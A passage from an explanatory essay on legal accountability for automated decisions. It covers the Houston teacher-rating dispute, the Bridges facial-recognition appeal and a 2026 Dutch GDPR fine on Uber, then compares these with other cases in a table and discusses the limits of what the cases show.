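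Mistakes were also hard to correct, because each score depended on other people's. In a much simpler system, suppose four teachers' pupils improve by 10, 12, 14 and 24 points, and the district rates any teacher below the average as poor. The average is 15, so the third teacher is rated poor. If the 24 was a typing error for 16, the correct average is 13 and the third teacher should have passed. Checking the third teacher's own data would not have revealed the error, because those data were correct.

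In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' main claim go to trial. The US Constitution forbids a public employer to take away a protected job without a fair procedure, and he reasoned that a teacher who can't check a score has no real chance to contest it. If a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm that people can't challenge, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". He didn't order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

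Of these disputes, the Houston case most supports the view that accountability needs an explanation. The teachers knew who had rated them, and they didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, because the injury was being unable to check the scores. But Smith rejected their argument that the system was irrational, so the case doesn't establish that the scores were inaccurate. The constitutional rule applies only to public bodies, so a private lender's customers couldn't rely on it.

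### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people it was looking for. If the software found a match, an officer looked at both pictures before anyone approached the person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the police cameras in Cardiff while Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. He wasn't on the list, but he objected to the scanning itself and took the force to court.

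The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds in August 2020. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and the force's assessment of the risks to people's data was inadequate. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes.

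The force hadn't checked whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The vendor wouldn't disclose its training data, for commercial reasons, and without those data an expert for Bridges couldn't say whether the software was biased. The Court found the vendor's secrecy understandable but said it didn't excuse the force, which couldn't delegate its legal duty. There was no proof that the software was biased, but the force lost because it hadn't tried to find out whether it was.

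A lender that buys a credit model could learn from this. The Court wanted the force to satisfy itself about bias, either directly or through somebody independent. It didn't ask for an account of how the network recognised faces, which may not have been possible. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested later software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At the settings the police normally used, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups or between the sexes, but at lower settings the software produced more false matches for black people. The testers used photographs of volunteers and didn't need the vendor's training data.

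Bridges himself got a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and no money.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers. The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

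The case began in France. In 2020 a human rights group complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives its two findings, which cover the years 2018 to 2022:

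- Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, which the GDPR prohibits when the effects are serious. Its systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.
- Uber didn't tell drivers enough about this automated decision-making.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to contest suspensions, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is weak evidence of how many people lost income over the whole period. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October the Board said there was still no final court decision.

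The authority could reach its first finding without examining how well the fraud software worked, because the finding rested on what the CNIL called the "complete absence of human intervention". This is the clearest example of a regulator penalising an organisation for how it made decisions, regardless of why the system produced its results. The UK has since relaxed its own version of the ban behind that finding (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026).

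To challenge a suspension, a driver needs to know more than the finding. Uber's systems flagged some drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A driver who had taken a detour around a closed road could easily explain that, but only after learning which trip had caused the suspension.

The drivers receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation. The fine is useful mainly as a deterrent, since a regulator can penalise errors that most victims never pursue. At about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, it is large enough for the company to notice, but it must first be upheld on appeal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been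 annulled by courts or was still being contested by companies.

### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | Decision | Who was answerable | What the challengers knew about the system | Outcome | Did the lack of an explanation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Refusing a refund that the chatbot had offered | Air Canada | Only what the chatbot had written | C$812.02 after 15 months | No, the screenshot was enough |
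| Robodebt | Demanding repayment of benefits | The department, senior officials and ministers | The averaging rule, once people worked it out | Refunds, compensation and a Royal Commission | Not in court, but it made the debts harder to contest |
| Horizon | Prosecuting subpostmasters for shortfalls | The Post Office, with Fujitsu as supplier | Almost nothing about known faults | Quashed convictions, up to two decades late | Yes, because the fault records were hidden |
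| Houston | Rating teachers, with dismissal possible | The school district | A general description, but not the code | A settlement that limited use of the scores | Yes, it was the main ground of the claim |
| Bridges | Scanning faces for a police list | South Wales Police | Not the training data | A declaration that the scanning was unlawful | Partly, though a test for bias would have answered that complaint |
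| Uber | Suspending drivers' accounts | Uber | Too little, according to the regulator | A fine, now under appeal | Not for the ban, but it did for the drivers |

Moffatt shows that someone can get redress without an explanation of the system, but Horizon shows that people can be harmed even when they know which organisation is responsible. These two cases can't show how often either situation arises.

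Every challenge in the table succeeded at least in part, but the table may overrepresent successes because losing cases attract less attention. In 2016 Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that a court shouldn't have considered his COMPAS risk score when it sentenced him, because the company that made COMPAS wouldn't disclose how it weighed the facts. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It pointed out that he could check the answers that went into the score, and required only that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits. He was like an applicant who can correct a mistaken default but can't find out how much her postcode counted against her.

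Many disputes never start. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land. People who don't know they can complain, or that a computer made the decision, won't appear in any list of cases, so the table probably over-represents errors that victims could see for themselves, such as a wrong fare or an impossible debt.

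The table can't isolate the effect of secrecy either, because the cases differ in other ways. Moffatt wanted a few hundred dollars from an airline that had already admitted its chatbot was misleading, while the subpostmasters faced a prosecutor determined to defend its computer system. Even with the same access to Horizon's records, their cases would have been harder to win. Robodebt took years to stop even though its rule was simple.

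These cases also don't test the situation that worries philosophers most, in which a lender, say, has opened all its records and tested its model properly but still can't say why it refused somebody. In Horizon and Houston, people held the missing information and didn't want to share it. Only Bridges clearly involved a learning system that its own makers might not have been able to explain, and the Court decided that case on the force's failure to test the system.
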